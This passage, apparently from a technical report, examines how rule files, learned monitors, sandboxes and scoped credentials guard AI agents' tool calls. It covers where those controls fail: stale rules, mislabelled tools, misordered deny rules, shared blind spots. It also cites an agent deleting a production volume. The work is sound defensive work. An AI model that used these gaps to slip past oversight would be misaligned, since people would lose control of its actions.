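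A threshold chosen for one model may also be wrong for its replacement. Watcher's cheaper configuration uses Sonnet 4.6 for the final decision and refers fewer calls to it. Its recall on the most severe actions is 88.4%, compared with 92.9% for the default. Customers can substitute their own models, and if they keep the same threshold, Apollo may never have tested that combination.

A replacement model therefore needs a new evaluation, and comparing total error rates isn't enough. If the old and new models each stop 90 of 100 harmful calls, but only 85 of those are the same, the new model lets through five calls that the old one stopped.

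A team can find such changes by running both models on the same recorded calls. When the verdicts agree, both models are right or both are wrong, so people only need to label the disagreements to learn which model makes fewer mistakes. If the models disagree on 2% of 10,000 calls, people label 200 calls. Some disagreements will be noise, since Claude Sonnet 5 changed 1.3% of its AgentDojo verdicts when the only edit was an added space. Running each model twice would show how many. The recorded calls also need to be recent, so that the comparison covers the tools agents use now.

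## How curated rules are kept current

A monitor can improve when its developers replace the model behind it, but hand-written rules improve only when somebody edits them. That upkeep has four steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a gap | Logs of calls and lists of tools | A tool or call that needs a decision | Nobody looks at calls that a broad rule allows |
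| Write a rule | The gap and the tool's definition | A pattern with a verdict | The pattern is too narrow, too broad or can never match |
| Test it | The rule and example calls | Counts of misses and false blocks | The examples include few harmful calls |
| Retire it | The rule's purpose, age and recent matches | A shorter rule file | Nobody knows whether the rule is still needed |

### Noticing a gap

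The easiest way to find gaps in the rules is to log every call with the rule or default that decided it. Sorting the unmatched calls by tool shows where rules are missing. The team should also review the calls that its broad allow rules, such as `Bash(python *)`, let through. For MCP servers, comparing today's `tools/list` response with yesterday's reveals new tools before an agent calls them, and a check like SchemaCaps can flag existing tools that now accept more inputs.

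A log contains only what agents have already done. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, describe SafeAudit, which looks for unsafe behaviour that nobody has seen yet:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of an agent's tools, lists realistic sequences of calls and suggests how each could go wrong.
2. The model turns each suggestion into test cases, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent.
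3. For every case in an existing safety benchmark, a model writes a short rule that would have prevented the harm. A program picks a small set of rules that together make all the benchmark's cases safe, and a person removes duplicates.
4. SafeAudit adds these rules to the agent's instructions one by one and runs the new test cases. The cases that are still unsafe after the last rule are "rule-resistant".

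The result is

uncovered rate = generated cases still unsafe / all generated cases.

In one such case, the user wants the agent to reply to an invoice email and include the payment link from that email. The agent replies to the right email but copies the link from a different email, which may be malicious. Each call looks ordinary, so a rule that matches patterns in single calls would miss the error.

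SafeAudit generated 500 cases for each of twelve sets of tools, such as email and travel booking, and ran them on three small models. The headline figure for uncovered unsafe behaviour is more than 20%. The 36 individual rates, one for each set of tools on each model, range from 5.6% to 78.0% and average 31%. A model simply asked for unsafe cases found fewer in all 36 comparisons.

The cases behind the 20% aren't weighted by how often they occur, and the rules were only advice in the agent's instructions, so the figure doesn't mean that a rule file would miss a fifth of harmful calls. A case counts as uncovered if no rule addresses it or if the agent ignored a rule that does. *PolicyBank* (2026) distinguishes the two, using "policy gap" only for a written policy that gives the wrong answer for some action. The distinction probably matters a lot here, because GPT-5 left 7% to 13% of cases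 uncovered on five sets of tools and Qwen3-32B left 28% to 46% on the same sets.

A team could adapt the method by running the generated calls through its real rule file, so that any miss would be due to the rules alone. Someone would still have to decide which calls are harmful. When Chen and colleagues used a different model to make this judgement, the uncovered rate for one set of email tools fell from 56.4% to 45.8%.

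### Writing a rule, by hand or with a model

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give rules three parts: a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule in their language might read:

```
rule @confirm_deletion
trigger PythonREPL
check is_destructive_cmd
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to run Python code, a short function tests whether the code is destructive. If it is, the software asks the user whether to run it. The software can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or make the model reconsider.

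Either a person or a language model can write the rule and its function. OpenAI's o1 received a description of the agent, three sample rules and a tenth of the risky test cases, and the rules it wrote flagged 87.26% of the remaining risky code. For simulated household robots, the paper's abstract reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, which means the rules would stop about 71 of 100 hazardous tasks, along with about three harmless ones. But the body of the paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would make it the recall. The false-negative rate is therefore either about 29% or about 4%, and it is unclear from the paper which is right.

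Precision would also be far lower in ordinary use, where harmful calls are much rarer than in a test.

Some of o1's rules were too narrow and others too broad. A rule to protect important configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. A rule against spilling liquids banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), a model writes rules after an incident. After each tool call, the agent checks the result against plain-English descriptions of incidents, such as a sensitive file copied into an unprotected folder. If the result matches one, the agent repairs the damage where it can, then writes a rule to block any later plan that would cause the same incident. Writing the rule took 36 to 94 seconds, depending on the type of agent.

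GPT-5 could also write the incident descriptions. Its descriptions detected 84.6% of incidents involving code, 96.0% of those in simulated households and 88.6% of those in a web browser. In each setting, the agent then prevented about 90% of repeat incidents. The tests repeated the same incidents, so they give little evidence about variants, and the browser results come from only 44 incidents. Because a model interprets the rules each time, the verdicts are not repeatable as they would be with a text pattern.

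Both projects report how many rules a set of tasks needed:

| Tasks | Rules | Tasks per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 750 coding tasks (AgentSpec, and again in AIR) | 25 | 30 |
| 250 household tasks (AgentSpec) | 12 | 21 |
| 250 household tasks (AIR) | 20 | 12.5 |
| 210 browser tasks (AIR) | 25 | 8.4 |

The coding benchmark has 25 kinds of risk with 30 similar tasks each, so one rule per kind was often enough. A team's own incidents will probably vary more. According to Xiao and colleagues, a new kind of risk usually needs a new rule, so the work of keeping rules current depends more on the variety of harms than on the number of calls.

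### Rules extracted from a written policy

Many companies already have a policy in prose. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, have a language model turn each clause into candidate rules, five times over, and keep those that a majority of the attempts produce. Ordinary software checks each candidate before the vote. For the policies of an airline and a shop in a public benchmark, it found these defects:

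| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| The rule checks an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule demands confirmation for harmless lookups | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Defective candidates | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

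The last kind of defect came from a clause telling the agent to authenticate customers first. The model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past that step. When Yu and colleagues repeated the extraction with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

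With the checks on, the finished rules reduced policy violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's state-changing calls, and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the retail agent's. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 came from two clauses that had no rule. The checks can't find a rule that the model never proposed, so a person still has to go through the policy and identify which rule, if any, enforces each clause.

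A defect in a second benchmark is more relevant to changing tools. One rule was supposed to stop messages to unknown recipients by checking an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was called `recipients`, so the rule never matched and raised no error. The same mismatch affected tools for the chat service Slack, where 15 of 105 attacks got through. An automatic repair replaced the condition with a broader one and stopped all 15, but the share of ordinary Slack tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

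A tool's developer could cause the same mismatch by renaming an argument. NOMOS repeats some checks whenever it loads a rule file, but it checks argument names only when it first compiles the rules. A team should recheck the argument names every time an input schema changes.

### Rules about effects

A rule to ask before any call that deletes data can still work after a tool is renamed, provided that the software can tell which calls delete data. Although AgentSpec's `is_destructive_cmd` looks like such a rule, Wang and colleagues give `rm` as their example of a destructive command and suggest detecting file removal by searching the code for text such as `os.system("rm")`. A function written that way misses deletions made by a command with a new name, just as a denylist does.

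MCP lets a server's developer label each tool with hints about its effects. `readOnlyHint` means the tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` means its changes may go beyond adding things. Two more hints cover whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool reaches outside systems. By default, a tool with no hints is treated as able to change things and possibly destructive. A rule to ask about every tool not labelled safe therefore covers new tools as soon as they are added.

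Only the developer vouches for the labels. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns on its official blog that "An untrusted server can lie", for instance by labelling a tool read-only when it deletes files. The standard tells client software to distrust hints from untrusted servers, but most clients trust any server the user has installed. Even an honest developer's labels can be too coarse. GitHub's `pull_request_review_write` has one set of hints for creating, submitting and deleting reviews, so a rule that relies on those hints has to treat all three actions alike.

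Many tools have no annotations. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub, and only 325 (17.5%) had them. The share may be higher on remote servers in the official registry. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on those servers and found that developers widely fill in the annotation fields, though these give only coarse hints about a call.

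Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *When Neither Side Confirms* that 70% of destructive tools in the registry have neither a destructive label nor their own confirmation step, though the 95% interval is wide (43% to 88%). In 39 of 41 open-source client applications and developer kits, the label did not affect whether a person had to approve the call. Codex was one of the two exceptions.

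The same team calculated what would happen if clients asked users to approve every tool not labelled safe. They paired 269 destructive tools with 25 client applications. By default, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. The stricter policy would reduce this to 5.4%, all involving tools mislabelled as safe. It would also raise the share of harmless tools that trigger a prompt from 32.5% to 82.6%. The harmless-tool percentages cover only tools that a simple program had flagged as suspicious, but the increase is large enough to lead many users to set a broad allow rule.

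A team can avoid most of those approval prompts by keeping its own table of labels for the tools its agents use. A language model can propose the labels, much as IRIS uses one to label library functions, and a person can check the ones that would let a call run without approval. Errors in those labels are more serious than a wrong "destructive" label, which only adds some unnecessary prompts, because an agent can delete a database with a tool wrongly labeled "read-only".

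### Testing on examples and recorded calls

A team can turn every gap it finds into a permanent test. If `git -C . push` once got past the rules, it belongs on a list of calls the rules must block. A second list should hold calls the rules must not block, such as an `rm -rf build` that they wrongly blocked before. Codex's `match` and `not_match` fields can hold such examples for a single rule. The whole file needs testing too, because a call that one rule misses may match another. OpenAI's command for checking a call, `codex execpolicy check`, can apply several rule files at once.

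New rules can also conflict with old ones. *VEPA* (2026), a system for policies that change over time, treats two rules as conflicting if they give opposite verdicts on at least one possible action. In Claude Code and Codex, the stricter rule applies without warning, so a new deny rule can disable an allow rule that somebody relies on.

Replaying recorded tool calls can expose mistakes that are hard to see in a rule's text. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, NOMOS's model misread a clause telling the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule blocked payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which the agent should request payment. The rule passed every structural check, but when Yu and colleagues replayed it on recorded sessions in which the agent had completed its task, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition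 also applied to a tool for restoring a phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. The right repair was to stop applying the rule to payment requests and keep it for line restoration.

Replay results need some interpretation. NOMOS flags a rule only if the rule refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful sessions, so one airline rule that refused five of six bookings was not flagged. Most such refusals were reasonable, because the recorded agent had skipped a confirmation that the policy requires. The recording can't show what an agent would do after a refusal.

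Recorded calls include few harmful ones and none to a newly added tool. Generated cases like SafeAudit's can supply some of the missing harmful calls. To cover ordinary traffic the recordings miss, a team can run the new rules alongside the old ones for a while, with only the old ones enforced. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) does this on sampled live traffic and records where the two versions disagree.

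### Retiring rules and exceptions

Deny rules are usually worth keeping. They use few resources, and ten of the 42 network intrusions described earlier triggered only rules that nobody had updated for two years. Before anyone deletes a deny rule for a tool that no longer exists, they should look for the tool's replacement, since the work may have moved there, as it did when GitHub merged its review tools.

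Allow rules and other exceptions need an expiry date, because they remove protection and tend to stay in place. Codex's rule format has no field for one, but a team can write the date in the `justification` field and have a script remove expired rules. For an invented storage program called `quickstore`, an entry might be:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["quickstore", "list"],
    decision = "allow",
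    justification = "Photo migration. Owner: Ada. Expires 2027-03-31.",
    match = ["quickstore list photos"],
    not_match = ["quickstore delete photos"],
)
```

If Ada still needs the rule in April, prompts will interrupt her work and she will ask for it back. Otherwise, it lapses without anyone having to investigate it. Expiry therefore makes the person who benefits from an exception justify it. This fails if people renew every exception automatically. Expiry can also stop an unattended job overnight, so the script should warn the owner a week or two before the rule expires.

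### A monthly budget

How much upkeep a team can manage depends mainly on how many tools need attention. Suppose a team has 16 hours (960 minutes) a month for this work. All the numbers here are invented:

| Task | Number per month | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at a new or changed tool | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Write a rule, for one tool in four | 15 | 20 | 300 |
| Test the rule | 15 | 10 | 150 |
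| Have a second person review it | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| Renew or drop an expired exception | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Total | | | 840 |

The team finishes with two hours to spare. Each tool takes 3 + ¼ × 40 = 13 minutes on average, and exceptions take an hour, so the most it can handle is

(960 − 60) / 13 ≈ 69 tools a month.

Above 69 tools a month, the backlog grows. At 90 a month, about 21 are left over each month, and after a year about 250 are waiting. If the team reviews the oldest first, a new tool then waits about 3.6 months for a decision. If coverage starts at 90% and 3% of harmful calls move each month, as assumed earlier, coverage would by then be about 81% and still falling. The earlier example, in which a constant two-month lag held coverage at 85%, applies only to a team that keeps pace with the changes.

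Having a model draft the rules would help, but less than its speed suggests. Suppose writing a rule takes 2 minutes instead of 20, but review takes 15 minutes instead of 10 because the drafts contain more mistakes. The team could then handle 92 tools a month, which is just enough. But if faster drafting leads the team to consider rules for half of the tools instead of a quarter, it could handle only 54, fewer than when people wrote every rule.

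Reviewing each new tool only when an agent first calls it saves more time. If agents call only 30 of the 90 new tools in a given month, the work takes seven and a half hours. This is safe only if calls that match no rule stop for approval.

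## How rules and monitors can share the work

A team can cover tools that its rules don't name by stopping every unmatched call for approval. It can also send those calls to a learned monitor and keep fixed rules for known tools with clearly defined arguments, where rules work best because software can check exactly whether a condition holds. For example, software can enforce "Don't cancel a ticket after the flight has left" if it can look up the flight, but it has no exact way to check "Don't delete anything the user would miss."

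### Checks that read the database

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested exact checks on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service work. The airline's tools run any well-formed call, including calls that its written policy forbids. Of the failures by an agent using GPT-4o mini, 78% left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

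The team added four checks. Each is a short function that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The team also compared the blocked calls with the correct solution to each task:

| Check | Calls it blocks | Blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible | 161 | 161 |
| Read first | Changing a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 |
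| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags or removing them | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

With the checks, the agent's success rate over 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Safety checks usually reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, but here a forbidden cancellation would have made the task fail anyway. The reason given with each rejection may also have helped the agent find a better plan.

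In one task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The same false information could mislead a monitor that reads only the conversation, whereas the cancellation check looks up the booking.

The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42, so a fixed check can also repeat the same mistake consistently. When the team removed checks one at a time from a larger set of five, only removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate. Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the policy and tested them on a single set of airline tasks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. They found no gain in a simulated shop whose tools already refuse forbidden calls. Like any other rule, the cancellation check would miss a new `cancel_trip` tool until somebody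 extended it.

Two results on the AgentDojo benchmark suggest that exact conditions matter a great deal. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites a test of Progent, which applies rules to tool names and arguments. Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied general rules, such as requiring approval before any payment, to recorded AgentDojo sessions. The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. They flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless sessions. On banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless sessions, because ordinary banking involves payments.

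### The guards in GuardianAgentBench

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 580 scenarios with 81 tools for work such as email, calendars and customer service. In nearly a third of them, a tool returns a problematic result, such as an error, incomplete data or an attacker's instruction.

Three guards review each proposed call. One checks the arguments, a second looks for a necessary tool that the agent has skipped, and a third looks for redundant or irrelevant calls. If a guard finds a problem, the agent gets an explanation and up to two more tries. If those also fail, the software blocks the call and alerts a person.

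Without the guards, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. With the guards on, it passed 30 of the scenarios it had failed (19.9%) and failed two of those it had passed (0.5%).

Naik and colleagues call the guards rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes all three judgements, so the results are evidence for a monitor with a narrow set of questions, not for fixed rules. The same model also helped write the scenarios and graded the results, so it may have favoured corrections it would have made itself. The failures were mostly mistakes in doing the task, such as leaving out a required call, so the 19.9% does not measure recall for harmful actions.

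Fixed rules could do part of this work. Ordinary software can check that a required argument is present, or that the agent calls `check_conflicts` before `create_event`. But somebody has to write down each pair of tools that must run in order, while a model can often work out the order from the tools' descriptions.

### Blocking calls with unknown effects

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, take the strictest approach to unknown calls. Their system checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and a call runs only if

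(at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (every check finishes without an error).

The team proved that the software applies this formula correctly, but not that people wrote the right policy or that the information about each tool is accurate.

The team described the effects of 199 tools for DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. LEANGUARD blocks a call if it can't determine the call's effect from these descriptions. It stopped 24,461 calls during attacks in six subject areas, and 3,187 of those calls (13%) had an effect it couldn't model. Across the whole test, general shell commands made up almost half of the calls with unknown effects. Others included orders to buy shares at the market price, since their total cost isn't known in advance.

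As with a strict allowlist, new tools can't lower coverage, but the agent can't use them for harmless work either until somebody describes them.

With LEANGUARD, attacks that directly instructed the agent succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of that drop occurred because the team had given the agents no permission to change anything, so they couldn't make a booking or place a trade. LEANGUARD also refused to register patients in the medical tasks.

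Of the 1,918 ordinary tasks that succeeded only without LEANGUARD, 67 (3.5%) were first blocked at a call with an unknown effect. This probably understates how many tasks unknown effects could block, because it counts only the first block in each task. An agent with permission to make changes might have run into an unknown effect later. In finance, 60 of the 149 lost tasks were first blocked at a call with an unknown effect.

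The safety gain from this default also looks small by the same kind of count. Across matched sessions, LEANGUARD would have stopped at least one call in 2,596 attacks, and the first such call had an unknown effect in only 153 of them. Most of these first calls would have been stopped because they lacked permission or were invalid. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need to change anything, direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with no loss of completed work.

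*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* defends strict defaults by arguing that wrongly allowing a call is worse than wrongly blocking one. A user can see a blocked task and ask for a better rule, but nobody may be able to undo a harmful call. This argument holds up well for payments and permanent deletions but is weaker for routine calls, because users who are blocked too often tend to add a broad allow rule.

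### Sending unknown calls to a monitor

With a monitor, the default for an unmatched call can be a review. *HASTE* (2026) gives an example in pseudocode:

1. Block the call if it matches an explicit prohibition.
2. Allow it if it only reads data or is on a list of routine actions.
3. Otherwise, have a model judge its actual effects, and block it if the model finds it unsafe.

Auto mode follows a similar order. The model's approval should not be able to cancel a deny rule, because an attacker who persuades the model could then get past both the model and the rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) states this principle as "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse".

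Software can get this order wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists several such faults. In one, an old "always allow" answer overrides a newer deny rule. In another, a deny rule is overridden by approval from a hook, which is a script that runs before a tool call. A team should therefore test its deny rules with the monitor and its other settings switched on.

### Coverage of the two together

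Let *c* be the coverage of the rules, and *m* the share of the rules' misses that the monitor catches. A harmful call gets through only if both miss it, so

combined coverage = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*).

In the earlier example, the rules initially cover 90% of harmful calls, and 3% of harmful calls move to unlisted tools each month. If the monitor catches 83% of what the rules miss, combined coverage starts at 1 − 0.10 × 0.17, or about 98%. After a year without updates, the rules cover only 62.4%, and combined coverage is 1 − 0.376 × 0.17, or about 94%.

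The monitor may do worse on unlisted tools. By the end of the year, the rules miss 30.6% of all harmful calls because they go through unlisted tools, and another 6.9% on listed ones. If the monitor catches 60% of the first group and 83% of the second, the share that gets through is

30.6% × 0.40 + 6.9% × 0.17 ≈ 13.4%,

and combined coverage is about 87%.

| Safeguard (illustrative figures) | At the start | After a year, monitor equally good on unlisted tools | After a year, monitor catches 60% on unlisted tools |
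|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 90% | 62% | 62% |
| Monitor alone | 83% | 83% | 76% |
| Both | 98% | 94% | 87% |

Even after a year without updates, the rules add about 11 percentage points to the share of harmful calls that the monitor stops alone. Upkeep is still worthwhile, because updating the rules with a constant two-month lag would raise the combined share from 87% to about 96%, and fewer than a third as many harmful calls would get through.

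These figures assume that the monitor's misses are independent of the rules' misses. The 83% comes from auto mode's test on 52 overeager actions, including some that rules might also have stopped. The monitor may catch a smaller share of the calls that rules miss, since those may be harder than average. For example, neither a text rule nor a monitor that reads only the conversation can detect what `make clean` will delete. If the monitor caught only half of the rules' misses, combined coverage would be 95% at the start and 81% after a year.

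*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives weak evidence of such shared blind spots. In a test on 630 actions, a set of 170 rules missed 6.4% of the dangerous ones, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 missed 1.7%. If the misses were independent, about 0.1% would get past both. The combined system missed 0.3%, which is only one of about 344 dangerous actions. The rules' miss rate is also artificially low, because Yang had added rules for some of these cases after earlier versions missed them.

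Combining rules with a monitor also adds false positives, because either one can block a harmless call. In Yang's test, the false-positive rate rose from 2.1% with rules alone to 4.8% with both. The monitor tended to flag routine commands such as copying files to a test server, perhaps because it had no information about which servers the team uses for testing.

Allow rules can reduce combined coverage, because a call that matches one may never reach the monitor. Suppose allow rules match a fifth of the harmful calls that the rules miss at the start. Then 2% of all harmful calls skip the monitor, and the share that gets through doubles from 1.7% to 3.4%.

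### Rules and monitors compared

| | Hand-written rules | Learned monitors |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | Need a new rule, unless an old pattern or the default covers them | Can judge them without a new rule, but with uncertain accuracy |
| Predictability | Same verdict for the same call and data | Verdicts can vary; auto mode repeated about 95% of its verdicts in one test |
| Explanation of a verdict | The rule that decided it | A written reason, which may not reflect what decided it |
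| Running cost | Very low | An extra 3–5% of the agent's cost for Watcher |
| Delay | About 2 milliseconds in Yang's test | About 1.3 to 1.6 seconds in the same test |
| Upkeep | New rules as tools change, and removal of old exceptions | Edits to the policy and trusted places, and new tests when the model changes |

The delay adds up slowly. At 1.5 seconds each, 200 reviews take five minutes, and fixed rules can settle many of the calls first.

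An exact explanation can help the agent as well as the person who maintains the rules. When Sankar and colleagues gave the agent the failed rule and a hint instead of only a refusal, the number of blocked calls on τ²-bench fell from 983 to 719. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Limits that don't judge the call

A sandbox, a narrowly scoped credential and a delay before deletion can limit harm without anyone deciding whether a particular call is dangerous. They also depend less on command names, so they can keep working when an agent switches from a familiar program to a script.

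Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to limit both files and network access. An agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys if there were no network limit, and could escape the sandbox and regain network access if there were no file limit.

OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff run Codex with limits on file writes and internet access. Codex can write to known development folders and reach expected internet domains. A few domains, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, are blocked, and unfamiliar ones need approval.

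Some tools may run outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the user's computer. For stronger isolation, a team can run all of Claude Code in a container, but this doesn't limit what a remote MCP server does on its own computers. Any permitted network connection can also leak data that the agent can read.

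Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The point is fair, even though Anthropic made it while introducing auto mode as an easier alternative. Broad allowlist entries reduce this work but carry some risk. OpenAI's example configuration allows `*.openai.com`, which also covers any address the company later adds under that domain.

Credentials can limit what an agent does at the service, whichever tool it uses. In the PocketOS incident, Abdelwahab writes, Railway's API handled the agent's request like one from an automated deployment script. If the agent's token could only manage web domains, the deletion would have failed through `curl`, an MCP server or Railway's command-line program. A network limit would not have blocked the deletion if the team had allowed Railway's address for ordinary work.

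The service has to offer suitably narrow permissions, and somebody has to choose them. Permissions can also widen over time. On AWS, permission for `s3:*` includes every action that AWS later adds to its storage service, while `s3:ListBucket` covers only one action.

Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour window, limits the damage when a harmful call gets through, if somebody notices in time. A volume deleted at 5 p.m. on Friday would be gone by 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. The delay does not raise coverage, because the harmful call still runs, and it can't reverse a payment or a password leak.

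Deletion delays inconvenience people who want to delete something. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a thread on Railway's forum, a user couldn't reinstall a service because the old volume still counted towards a storage limit. According to the reply, users couldn't force the deletion early. A button for this would have helped, but an agent with the same access could have used it too.

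Each new service needs its own settings. If a team adds a second storage provider, somebody has to allow its network address, create a token with the right permissions, and find out whether the provider delays deletions. If the address or token is missing, the agent can't do its work and somebody will soon notice. But the agent can still work if the token has too many permissions or the provider deletes data immediately, so the team may not discover either problem until it loses data.
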